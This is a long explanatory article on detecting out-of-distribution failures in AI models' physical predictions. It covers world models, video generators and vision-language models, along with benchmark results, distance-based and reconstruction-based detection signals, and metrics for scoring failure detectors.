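# Detecting out-of-distribution failure in AI models' physical commonsense reasoning

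## Physical commonsense, training data and what a failure detector does

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of how objects behave. A cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall. A ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists and will probably come out at the other end. A brick set down on a cardboard box may crush it, but will not pass through the lid without damaging it. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines physical commonsense as expectations that everyone picks up from daily experience and that need no textbook physics.

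AI models now make predictions of this sort too, and developers of robots and driving simulators build on them. These models learn from examples. When a scene differs from those examples, a model can be wrong even though its output looks as fluent or realistic as usual. Machine learning researchers call such a scene out-of-distribution (OOD). A failure detector scores each prediction and raises an alarm when the score is high enough to cast doubt on the prediction.

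### Models that predict physical events

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images or video together with text and reply in text. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 10,002 items, with questions such as which cube a moving cart will hit first, which of two balls is more elastic, and which can a ball is most likely to land in. The VLMs tested are now old and their scores no longer matter much, but the paper's explanation for the models' weakness is still useful. The researchers attributed much of it to training data with too little physical knowledge, and performance improved when they trained models further on physical examples.

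Video generators produce pixels, either from a written caption or by continuing an existing clip. Chen and colleagues gave ten of them 245 captions of small everyday events, such as a key switch turning and a lamp lighting up. Seedance 2.5, the best of the ten, produced a clip that was both true to the caption and physically plausible about 44% of the time. This figure is an imperfect measure of physical knowledge because generators often left out the described event altogether. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 also lets a user explore the generated scene and change it in real time.

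"World model" is the broader term for any model that predicts how a scene will develop. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A person who sees it infers that there is a pool below the frame and expects a splash within a second or two. A world model has to make the same kind of prediction.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, predicts the embedding of a hidden or future part of a video instead of the picture itself. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input internally. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes how a version of V-JEPA 2 can control a machine. The controller samples many sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and scores the result, usually by how close the predicted embedding is to the goal's embedding. No person looks at a picture during this process,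 so a bad prediction can lead directly to a bad action.

Neural substitutes for simulators work with physical quantities. *RigidFormer* (2026), a system from MIT and Meta, takes two recent positions of the points on every object, along with each object's mass, friction and bounciness. It predicts accelerations at four anchor points per object, uses them to compute where each object will be a moment later, then feeds the result back in and repeats. Such models are useful when the exact shapes that a conventional physics engine needs are unavailable. However, *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) notes that neural surrogates for physics equations can be very accurate on the kind of task they trained on, but often get sharply worse when a physical parameter takes a value that was not in the training data.

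The same worry applies to models that draw or embed a scene. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works and argues that current world models sample from the visual patterns in their training data rather than compute how a physical system evolves. It also found that only 6 of the 163 papers presenting a system offered a way to query an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs, so in most cases a user can't look up the weight or speed the model has in effect assigned to, for example, a falling cup.

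### What the training data covers

The training distribution is the range of situations in a model's training data and how often each occurs. Frequency matters as much as range. If a model is trained on a million bounces, and nearly all the balls rebound to about a quarter of the height they fell from, the data strongly support predicting a quarter but give little support for any other prediction, even if they include a few bouncier balls.

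An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this in terms of probability. An input x is out-of-distribution for training stage k if, for example, its probability under that stage's data, p_k(x), falls below a chosen cut-off τ_k. The definition is specific to a stage because large models are trained first on a huge general collection and later on narrower sets, and a scene can be common in one and missing from another.

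Applying that definition requires the training data, or at least a representative sample of it, and outsiders have neither for most large models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the indicators and the list of companies also changed. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

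Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose their training data. In December 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general over a disclosure law. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires only a high-level summary of the datasets, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. A federal judge refused to suspend it. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later. Even if the law stands, a summary of sources and collection dates will not show how often a particular event, such as a superball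 bouncing, appears in the footage.

Researchers often use a proxy to judge whether an event is out of distribution. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) use "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from routine, because the training data is undisclosed. They collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as a running child stumbling, cut each at the moment the mishap became unavoidable, and had video generators continue from there. Without extra guidance in the prompt, the generators tended to steer the scene back towards a routine action. This would be expected if mishaps were rare in the training data, but it does not prove that they were.

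Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced the same obstacle with VLMs in *OODBench* and used other models as a stand-in. Several models built for the task score how well an image matches the name of an object in it. Objects with anomalous scores become candidates, and people check the selection. A candidate counts as hard if the scoring models agree and simple if they do not.

Either proxy can mislead. Clips of people falling over are popular online, and a generator may well have trained on many of them. An object that one set of models matches poorly may be common in another set's training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points to an error in the other direction, where a model can look robust on a benchmark merely because the benchmark resembles its training data. Even if a scene is unfamiliar, the model's prediction about it may still be right.

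### Signals, thresholds and errors

An average benchmark score is little help in deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for valid, natural inputs on which world models fail badly. They found failures that conventional evaluations had not revealed. These failures recurred on fresh runs and persisted under small changes to the input.

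For each prediction, a detector computes a signal, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is less trustworthy, and raises an alarm when the signal exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm on a sound prediction, and a miss is a failure the detector doesn't flag.

"Failure" here means a prediction that is wrong by a stated standard, so the same prediction can be a failure by one standard and not by another. Chen and colleagues judge only the direction and order of a change, not its rate or extent. By their standard, a generated ball that bounces to knee height when it should have reached the shoulder does not count as a failure, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs a stricter standard.

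The ten predictions below are invented. The threshold is 0.60.

| Scene | Prediction | Signal | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet glass on a tilted tray | wrong | 0.92 | alarm: failure caught |
| Ball rolling behind a sofa at night | right | 0.81 | alarm: false alarm |
| Leaning stack of books | wrong | 0.77 | alarm: failure caught |
| Candle left in hot sun | wrong | 0.64 | alarm: failure caught |
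| Curtain in a draught | right | 0.58 | no alarm: success passed |
| Toy car meeting a wall | right | 0.45 | no alarm: success passed |
| Spoon dropped into water | right | 0.30 | no alarm: success passed |
| Cup standing on a shelf | right | 0.25 | no alarm: success passed |
| Boiled egg rolling off a counter | wrong | 0.20 | no alarm: miss |
| Apple released from a hand | right | 0.10 | no alarm: success passed |

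The detector catches three of the four failures (75%) and passes five of the six successes (83%). Balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, here 79%. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 80%. When failures are rare, plain accuracy can make a useless detector look good. If one prediction in a hundred were a failure, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

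Balanced accuracy changes with the threshold. At 0.15, the egg case would set off an alarm, but so would five of the six sound predictions, and balanced accuracy would fall to 58%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher signal than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The glass has a higher signal than all six successes, the books and the candle are each higher than five, and the egg is higher than only the apple. The failure therefore has the higher signal in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC measures how well the signal ranks predictions, but somebody still has to choose a threshold before the detector can run.

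Published detectors often come with both figures. *Foresight* (2026), a detector for robots that handle objects, is one example. It sets its threshold from held-out successful runs using conformal calibration, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones.

### Two bouncing balls

Two hypothetical cases make the signals easier to compare. In both, a model was trained on balls with a restitution near 0.5. Restitution (e) is the speed at which a ball leaves the floor divided by the speed at which it hits. Ignoring air resistance, both the drop height and the rebound height are proportional to the square of the ball's speed at the floor, so the ball rebounds to e² times the drop height. With e = 0.5, a ball dropped from 10 diameters rebounds to 2.5 diameters.

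**Case A** is a superball with e = 0.95 that looks like an ordinary ball until it bounces. Dropped from 10 diameters, it should rebound to 0.9025 × 10, or about 9.0 diameters. The model predicts 2.5, which is about 6.5 diameters too low.

**Case B** is an ordinary ball, with e = 0.5, in strange colours and lighting. Nothing in the training data looks like it, but the model correctly predicts 2.5.

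A useful detector raises an alarm in case A but not in case B, whereas one that responds only to appearance is liable to do the reverse. Detectors can use several signals. Distance from reference data is the gap between a new scene's embedding and those of stored examples that represent the training distribution. Prediction error, often called surprise, is the difference between what a world model predicted and what a camera then recorded. The model's own uncertainty can show up as spread, for instance when repeated runs on one scene give different rebound heights. To check agreement between text and visual predictions, a detector compares an answer in words with a generated continuation of the same scene. A law residual is the amount by which a prediction violates an equation it should satisfy, such as conservation of energy. A trained judge is a model trained or prompted to rate whether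 a scene or video is physically plausible.

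## Unfamiliar scenes, wrong predictions and impossible events

The superball (case A) and the strangely lit ball (case B) are both unlike the model's training data, but only one of the two predictions is wrong. Whether an event breaks a physical law is a third property, which is easy to confuse with unfamiliarity and error. It depends only on physics, not on what a model has seen or predicted.

### Eight combinations

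The three properties can occur in any combination. The examples below are invented and assume that the training data includes party balloons and cartoons. The last column refers to the event the model predicts, which is also what happens if the prediction is right.

| Scene and prediction | Input out-of-distribution? | Prediction wrong? | Predicted event breaks a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium balloon let go indoors; model predicts that it rises | no | no | no |
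| Drinking glass knocked onto tiles; model predicts that it survives, but it shatters | no | yes | no |
| Cartoon character runs off a cliff; model predicts that he hangs in the air | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary ball rolls at a wall; model predicts that it passes through | no | yes | yes |
| Case B: ordinary ball in strange colours and lighting; model predicts the right rebound | yes | no | no |
| Case A: superball; model predicts an ordinary ball's rebound | yes | yes | no |
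| Simulated ball hits an equal one and keeps its full speed; model predicts this from example clips | yes | no | yes |
| More cubes on a table than in any training clip; model predicts that one vanishes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the four wrong predictions should trigger an alarm. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar input would catch the superball and the vanishing cube, miss the glass and the ball at the wall, and raise two false alarms. A detector of impossible events would also catch two failures and raise two false alarms. On these eight cases, both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Real scenes do not fall evenly into the eight rows, so either detector may do better in practice. How much better depends on the mix of scenes and has to be measured.

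The balloon obeys the laws of physics but looks odd. A judge that has learned the rule "unsupported objects fall" will classify its motion as impossible. So will an energy check that leaves out the surrounding air, because the balloon gains both height and speed as it rises. That energy comes from the air, which sinks as the balloon goes up.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, tested VLMs on simulated collisions that break the laws of mechanics. They could not find out what the models had trained on, but reasoned that such events were less likely to be in the training data. Each model received the first frame of a clip and a multiple-choice question about the collision, along with two or three example clips from the same simulated world, with questions and answers. In one scenario, a moving object strikes an equally heavy one at rest and carries on at the same speed. GPT-4.1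 Mini answered 5% of these questions correctly, 69 percentage points below its score on the version that obeys the laws of mechanics.

In another scenario, a large, light object bounces off a small, much heavier one, which looks strange but obeys the laws of physics. Almost all of the 13 open models did considerably worse on it than on the ordinary version. One of them, Qwen2-VL, scored above 90% on nearly all the impossible scenarios but not on this one. Its high scores are weak evidence that it understood the altered physics. When the researchers replaced the example clips with unrelated frames and kept the text, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and scenario. The models were probably matching patterns in the example answers.

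### Kinds of shift

A scene can differ from the training data in its appearance, objects or physics, and each kind of difference causes different problems.

**Covariate shift**, as in Case B, changes how the input looks but not the right answer. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse on real footage than on simulated footage, although the same physical laws govern both. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) had a video model redraw simulated clips in a different visual style and asked VLMs the same questions about both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on the original clips and 47.8% on the redrawn ones. Some of that drop may not be due to style, because redrawing can also alter details that matter to the answer.

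Unseen objects are a more serious problem for a classifier than for a model that predicts motion, because an object's novelty may not affect how it moves. A classifier whose only labels are "ape" and "bear" must be wrong about a meerkat. A motion model can be right about a vase that was not in its training data, because the vase falls much as other things do.

In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much unfamiliar scenes affect prediction error in eight simulated tasks. They trained a separate world model from scratch for each task, so they knew what was in the training distribution, and then changed one feature of the scene. Their error measure covers only the parts of the picture that move. The error fell from 11.4 to 7.5 when the number of cubes to push was new, but rose from 63.7 to 93.7 when the cloth was an unfamiliar size. It quadrupled from 13.5 to 53.8 when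 a seven-jointed robot arm reached into regions missing from its training data, but was still lower than the error on cloth of a familiar size. Pixel errors on different tasks are only roughly comparable, but a large error does not prove that the scene is unfamiliar.

**Changed physical parameters**, such as different gravity, friction or restitution, alter the right answer but may not affect how the scene looks. Statisticians call a change in the relation between input and answer concept shift. Case A is an example. A definition based on the probability of the visible input would not count the frames before the bounce as out-of-distribution, and no detector can distinguish the superball from an ordinary ball from those frames alone. It needs later frames or other information about the material.

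### What a detector should be scored on

Researchers usually score out-of-distribution detectors on how well they separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test for most of these detectors. The paper is about image classification, but its argument also applies to physical prediction.

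They argue that the usual test doesn't match the purpose of such detectors. Papers that propose them generally say that the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes, but the test relies on an "outlier" label that is the same whatever the classifier answered. For example, a classifier may recognise an ape of a breed it never trained on and misidentify one of a familiar breed. If the unfamiliar ape counts as an outlier, the test penalises a detector for letting the correct answer through and rewards it for letting the mistake through. The label is also often arbitrary, because there is no objective point at which strange lighting makes a picture of an ape an outlier.

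Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a detector meant to catch a particular model's errors should be scored on those errors. The label is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For physical quantities, "wrong" has to mean "off by more than a stated tolerance". With a tolerance of one diameter, case A gets a 1 and case B a 0. If a second model had also trained on superballs and predicted the 9-diameter rebound, case A would get a 0 for that model, although the scene is the same.

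Some detection methods alter the model, which complicates this way of scoring. A method that makes a classifier less accurate may add blatant errors that are easy to catch, and so improve its AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With predictions ranked from most to least trusted, AURC is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on down the list. Lower is better, and a less accurate model's extra errors raise its score. The ten invented predictions that included the wet glass and the boiled egg have an AURC of 0.28. A perfect ranking of the same ten would give 0.11, and a random one would average 0.40, the overall error rate. When Jaeger and colleagues compared detection methods by AURC, the best overall was a simple baseline, the probability the classifier gives to its top answer.

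The argument depends on its premise about purpose, and its proponents accept that an outlier label is appropriate where nobody has defined a task, as in anomaly detection on unlabelled data. Even where a task exists, there are practical reasons to look for shift. Scoring a detector on failures requires the right answers, and a company moving a robot into a new warehouse may not have any yet. The company's measured error rates also come from past scenes and may stop applying when the scenes change, even if the predictions stay right. An alarm about shift then means that the company no longer has evidence for trusting the model, but it is not evidence that the next prediction is wrong. A detector based on distance between embeddings, for instance, may detect new scenery well and errors poorly, so it needs testing on both.

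### Copying the nearest familiar case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on what video generators do outside their training range. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, they trained small generators from scratch on simulated clips of simple flat shapes. One set showed a ball moving at constant speed, another two balls colliding without losing energy, and a third a ball falling under gravity while moving sideways. A generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the simulator's.

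For constant-speed motion, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new clips within the training range. The same measurement on the simulator's own clips gives 0.010, so there was almost no room for improvement. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Neither increasing the training set from 30,000 clips to 3 million nor increasing the model's size reduced the errors outside the range.

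New combinations of familiar objects gave a different result. The researchers picked four objects from a set of eight, which allows 70 combinations, and trained on 60 of them. On the other ten, people judged 67% of the generated clips physically implausible at first, but only 10% with more training data. More data can therefore help a great deal with new combinations of familiar objects, even though it hardly helps with another kind of unfamiliarity.

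Kang and colleagues attribute the failures outside the training range to the generator copying the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. If all the training clips show fast balls, some moving left and some right, a generator given a slow ball moving right may reverse its direction after the first few frames. Colour had the strongest influence on which example the generator copied, followed by size, velocity and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, a generator could turn a red square into a ball.

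A check on the output could catch either of these errors, since free-moving balls do not reverse and squares do not become round. It would not catch copying in case A, because a rebound to 2.5 diameters is what an ordinary ball would do.

These were small models trained on deliberately narrow data, so their results are weak evidence about today's large generators. The pattern seems to persist, though. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites another 2026 evaluation in which larger video models still imitated the nearest familiar example. The paper's own experiments found a readable signal of physical plausibility in the internal states of video generators, even when the videos they produced broke the laws in question. A physically wrong video therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

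### Weaker gravity and altered sizes

Gravity is a useful test of changed physics because almost all footage was filmed under the same gravity. Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, placed scanned objects in digital reconstructions of real scenes and used a physics simulator to compute their motion. They then made copies of the scenes with one change each, either making gravity ten times weaker or changing an object's position or size. They asked 54 open-weight VLMs "what if" questions about the altered scenes, such as whether one object would hit another if it started a metre further forward.

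Accuracy dropped when gravity was weaker, but was at least as high as on the original questions when objects were moved or resized. Cavada and colleagues suggest that such weak gravity is probably missing from the pictures and text the models were trained on. They also suggest that "what if" wording may itself encourage a model to reason, which would inflate the results for moved and resized objects.

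A second experiment gives firmer evidence about the cause because the researchers controlled part of the training. They left ten existing vision models unchanged and trained a small add-on for each to estimate the strength and direction of gravity in a clip. All the training clips had Earth's gravity of 9.81 m/s², while the test clips ranged from 0.98 to 20 m/s². With the vision model DINO, the error in strength rose from 14.9 to 33.3, while the error in direction fell from 13.8 to 9.3. Errors also rose for strength and fell for direction with the other nine models.

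The add-ons were trained with only one strength of gravity, so training did not require them to learn to estimate it from the motion. The direction of gravity was the same as in training. A clip can therefore be outside the training range for one quantity and inside it for another. An alarm for the whole scene would correctly flag the strength estimate but wrongly flag the direction estimate.

In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs a short video and one measurement in text, then asked them to calculate another measurement. For 161 of these questions, they multiplied the given measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700 and left the video unchanged. A model that uses the measurement should scale its answer by the same factor. For example, if a ball crosses five of its own widths each second and the text gives its width as 0.2 metres, its speed is 1 metre per second. If the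 text gives the width as 20 metres, the speed is 100 metres per second.

They scored answers by mean relative accuracy, which is the share of ten error tolerances that an answer meets. The tolerances range from 90% of the true value down to 5%. An answer of 1.25 metres per second when the true value is 1.0 is off by 25%, so it meets the seven loosest tolerances and scores 70%.

According to the paper's text, altering the measurement cut most models' scores by 80% and the strongest model's by 70%, but its tabulated results show smaller and much more varied drops. ChatGPT-5.1's score fell 73%, from 56.1 to 15.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by about half, from 60.9 to 29.9. Grok 4.1's fell by a third, and ChatGPT-5's by only 13%, though from a low starting score of 34.2.

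Li and colleagues attribute the losses to answers staying close to real-world magnitudes regardless of the values in the text. This can be only part of the explanation. Suppose a model always ignored the altered measurement and repeated the correct answer to the original question. With a factor of 5, its answer would be 80% too low and would meet one tolerance out of ten, and with the other nine factors it would meet none. Its average score would be about 1, far below what these models achieved. The models must have used the altered number in a fair share of cases, and in the rest fallen back on familiar magnitudes or made other mistakes.

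There is also a reasonable defence of the models. Someone who reads that a ball is 140 metres wide but sees it on a kitchen table will suspect a typing error. The test measures whether a model follows its input, so a model that fails it may still understand the scene.

### Videos of altered physics

Zhang and colleagues avoided that objection by altering the physics in the video itself. Their 15,229 questions concern simulated scenes in which up to two of six factors differ from normal: the direction of gravity, the strength of gravity, friction, restitution, air resistance, and a sideways force on moving objects. In one task, the model must identify which factor has changed, and "nothing has changed" is always one of the four options. In the thousands of questions where something has changed, a model that chooses this option is wrongly giving the answer that fits ordinary physics. The table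 shows how six models answered those questions, with every other wrong or unusable answer counted in the last column.

| Model | "Nothing has changed", without frames | "Nothing has changed", with frames | Correct, with frames | Other errors, with frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95% | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| Gemma4-12B | 39% | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 21% | 34% | 45% |
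| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 5% | 53% | 42% |

Qwen3.8-27B usually answered according to ordinary physics even when shown the altered motion, and it scored slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna rarely made this mistake. When they were wrong, they had usually detected an anomaly but named the wrong factor. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the GPT models could write up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and the others only 256. Still, VLMs clearly differ in how strongly they tend toward the familiar answer.

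Recognising what kind of change has occurred is also easier than judging its size. In another task, a model receives two clips with the same alteration and must classify a third as matching them or not. GPT-5.6 Sol was good at accepting true matches but poor at rejecting clips that had the same factor altered by a different amount. Judging the size matters in case A because a robot has to know how high the ball will bounce, not just that it is bouncy.

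Some questions ask for a number, such as the height of one bounce divided by the height of the one before. The researchers calculated how a fixed set of answers would score on these questions, for instance always giving 0.25 for the bounce ratio, which is the value for the ordinary ball in case B. The fixed answers scored 58%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the six models in the table on this task, scored 52% with the frames in order. This shows that a respectable average score is possible without looking at the frames, although the fixed answers had an advantage because the researchers chose them after seeing the correct ones and about half the questions concern unaltered scenes.

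### Failures that look normal

In many of these experiments, the model predicts an ordinary event, but not the one that occurs. Xue and colleagues saw this with a simulated robot pouring water. When the cup held more or less water than in any training clip, the predicted arm moved correctly and the pouring looked convincing, but the final water level could be wrong.

The mishap clips that Peddi and colleagues collected show the same thing in footage of real people. Reviewers compared the output of four video generators with what really happened. Without guidance, the best generator, Wan-2.7, showed the same event in 14.0% of the clips on which reviewers could decide, and the worst, Wan-VACE, in 6.8%. The researchers then had a VLM-based system examine only the frames before the cut and add a warning to the prompt if it predicted an accident. Wan-2.7's figure rose to 62.2%, with a wide margin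 of error (46% to 78%). The other three generators reached only 9% to 19%. At least for Wan-2.7, the frames evidently contained enough evidence to predict the accident, but the generator made little use of it without the warning.

"Normal" here describes the course of events, not every detail. Reviewers judged only 21% to 45% of the unguided clips physically realistic, depending on the generator, so many of these failures contained visible flaws. But these flaws don't reliably indicate whether the predicted event is right. With the warning, Wan-VACE showed the right event in 19.4% of clips instead of 6.8%, but the share of its clips that looked realistic fell from 21.2% to 7.7%. Peddi and colleagues think that generating fast falls and spills introduces physical errors. A detector that scored only realism would tend to rate this generator's clips higher when they left out the accident.

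If a wrong prediction shows an ordinary, physically possible event, a detector cannot find the error from the predicted video alone. It has to compare the video with something else, such as footage of what happened next or the same model's answer in words.

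## Distance from reference data

The simplest way to look for unfamiliar scenes is to compare each new one with stored examples. A detector runs a neural network over a reference set, such as the clips a world model trained on, and stores the embeddings. It then embeds each new scene with the same network and measures its distance from the stored embeddings. The detector can compute this distance without access to correct answers and before anything in the scene has moved. However, it can only catch errors on scenes whose embeddings lie far from the stored ones.

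### Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance

Nearest-neighbour distance is the gap between a new embedding and the closest stored ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the k-th closest. Each embedding φ(x) is first scaled to length 1, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖. If z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored embedding, the signal is

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k above 1, a single odd example in the reference set can't make everything near it look familiar. Some detectors use the mean distance to the k closest examples instead.

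Mahalanobis distance summarises the whole reference set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

d(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means dividing each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation and then combining the results by Pythagoras' theorem.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. One tracks the colours and lighting of a clip, and the other tracks how high a ball rebounds, in ball diameters, after a drop of 10 diameters. In the reference data, the two are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 respectively.

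| New clip | Deviation from the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual lighting | (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 |
| Unusual rebound | (0, 2) | 2 | √(4/0.25) = 4 |

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance puts the clip with unusual lighting farther from the reference data than the clip with an unusual rebound. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, because lighting varies a lot in the reference data and rebounds hardly vary. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, few of which have such a clear meaning.

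Mahalanobis distance works poorly when the reference data does not form a single cluster. If half the clips show bright daylight and half show night, the mean falls between the two groups, where there are no clips. A clip filmed at dusk could then get a distance near zero. Nearest-neighbour distance would give that clip a larger distance, but the detector would have to store and search the reference embeddings.

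### Reconstruction error and random network distillation

Two other methods measure unfamiliarity indirectly, by training a network on the reference data and checking how badly it does on a new input. Neither needs the reference data after training.

An autoencoder compresses an input x to a few numbers with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. If it is trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖², suggests that an input is unfamiliar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

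In the two-number embedding, for example, a linear autoencoder limited to one number keeps the lighting, which varies most, and fills in the average rebound. It rebuilds a clip with a deviation of (40, 0) perfectly, although the clip's Mahalanobis distance is 20. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can have zero reconstruction error far from all their training data. Large image generators can have a similar problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added noise to close-ups of textures and had a diffusion model remove it. The model often restored the pictures accurately, although it had trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

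Random network distillation uses a target network f, whose random weights never change, and a predictor network f̂, which is trained to match f's outputs on the reference data. The signal for a new input x is ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which should be larger for inputs unlike the training data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method for learning agents that explore new situations, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies it to the embeddings of a robot's camera images. The 2018 paper raises the objection that a sufficiently good predictor would match the target on every input, making the signal zero everywhere, so the method depends on the predictor failing to generalise.

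### Steering a planner away from unfamiliar states

A novelty score can also influence which action a robot takes. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses such a score in a planner with a DINO-WM-type world model. The world model embeds a camera image with DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and predicts the next embedding for a given action. Jing and Boularias trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a probability distribution, on embeddings of the world model's training images.

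Like the V-JEPA 2 controller, the planner tries out many action sequences in the world model. It keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Normally the cost is L_g, the squared difference between the final predicted embedding and the goal's. Jing and Boularias added the reconstruction error L_r of every predicted state along the way, with a weight w:

L = L_g + w Σᵢ L_r(zᵢ)

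They tested it on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes a pile of small particles, pushes a rope, or picks up and places a cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small, with only 100 sequences of five frames for the cloth. The table shows the Chamfer distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes, where lower is better. Chamfer distance compares two clouds of points by pairing each point with the nearest one in the other cloud.

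| Task | w = 0 (no penalty) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

At the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. These are the paper's headline results, but they reflect the best of four weights, so a user should expect somewhat smaller gains. The cloth results also vary erratically from one weight to the next, which suggests that five scenes are too few to measure the gain precisely. Still, every weight above zero reduced the distance for the rope and the cloth.

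Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty biases the planner against unseen states. A robot may avoid an unfamiliar but harmless route and take a worse one. The bias is smaller when the whole scene is strange, as with odd lighting, because the penalty then rises by a similar amount for every candidate and may hardly change their order. In a detector with a fixed threshold, the same rise could still push every score past the threshold.

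### When a wrong prediction looks familiar

Better plans don't prove that a novelty score can pick out the bad ones. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested directly whether it can, using two published world models. The task with DINO-WM was to steer an agent through a door in a wall, and the task with LeWM was to move a cube with a robot arm. Searching longer often made the plans worse. On the wall task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and dropped to 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The planner had found action sequences that seemed to work only because of errors in the world model.

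Tian and colleagues then took problems solved in an earlier round and tested whether any score could separate the later plans that failed from those that still worked. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.47 on the wall task and 0.46 on the cube task, slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. In nearly all the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame is. This is unsurprising, since the planner had selected plans whose predicted final states looked like the goal.

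The two results are compatible because a penalty only has to change how candidates rank during the search, while a detector has to separate good plans from bad ones across many problems. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer the robot's total movement from successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match that movement. The success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

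A wrong prediction can also look familiar without any search. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on collision-free drives past an obstacle. The data contained only safe steering near the obstacle, and the model learned to respond too weakly to the controls there. Replacing the safe steering with other steering hardly changed the predicted next state. However much they altered the steering, the average nearest-neighbour distance stayed below the threshold, which they had set to accept 90% of familiar cases.

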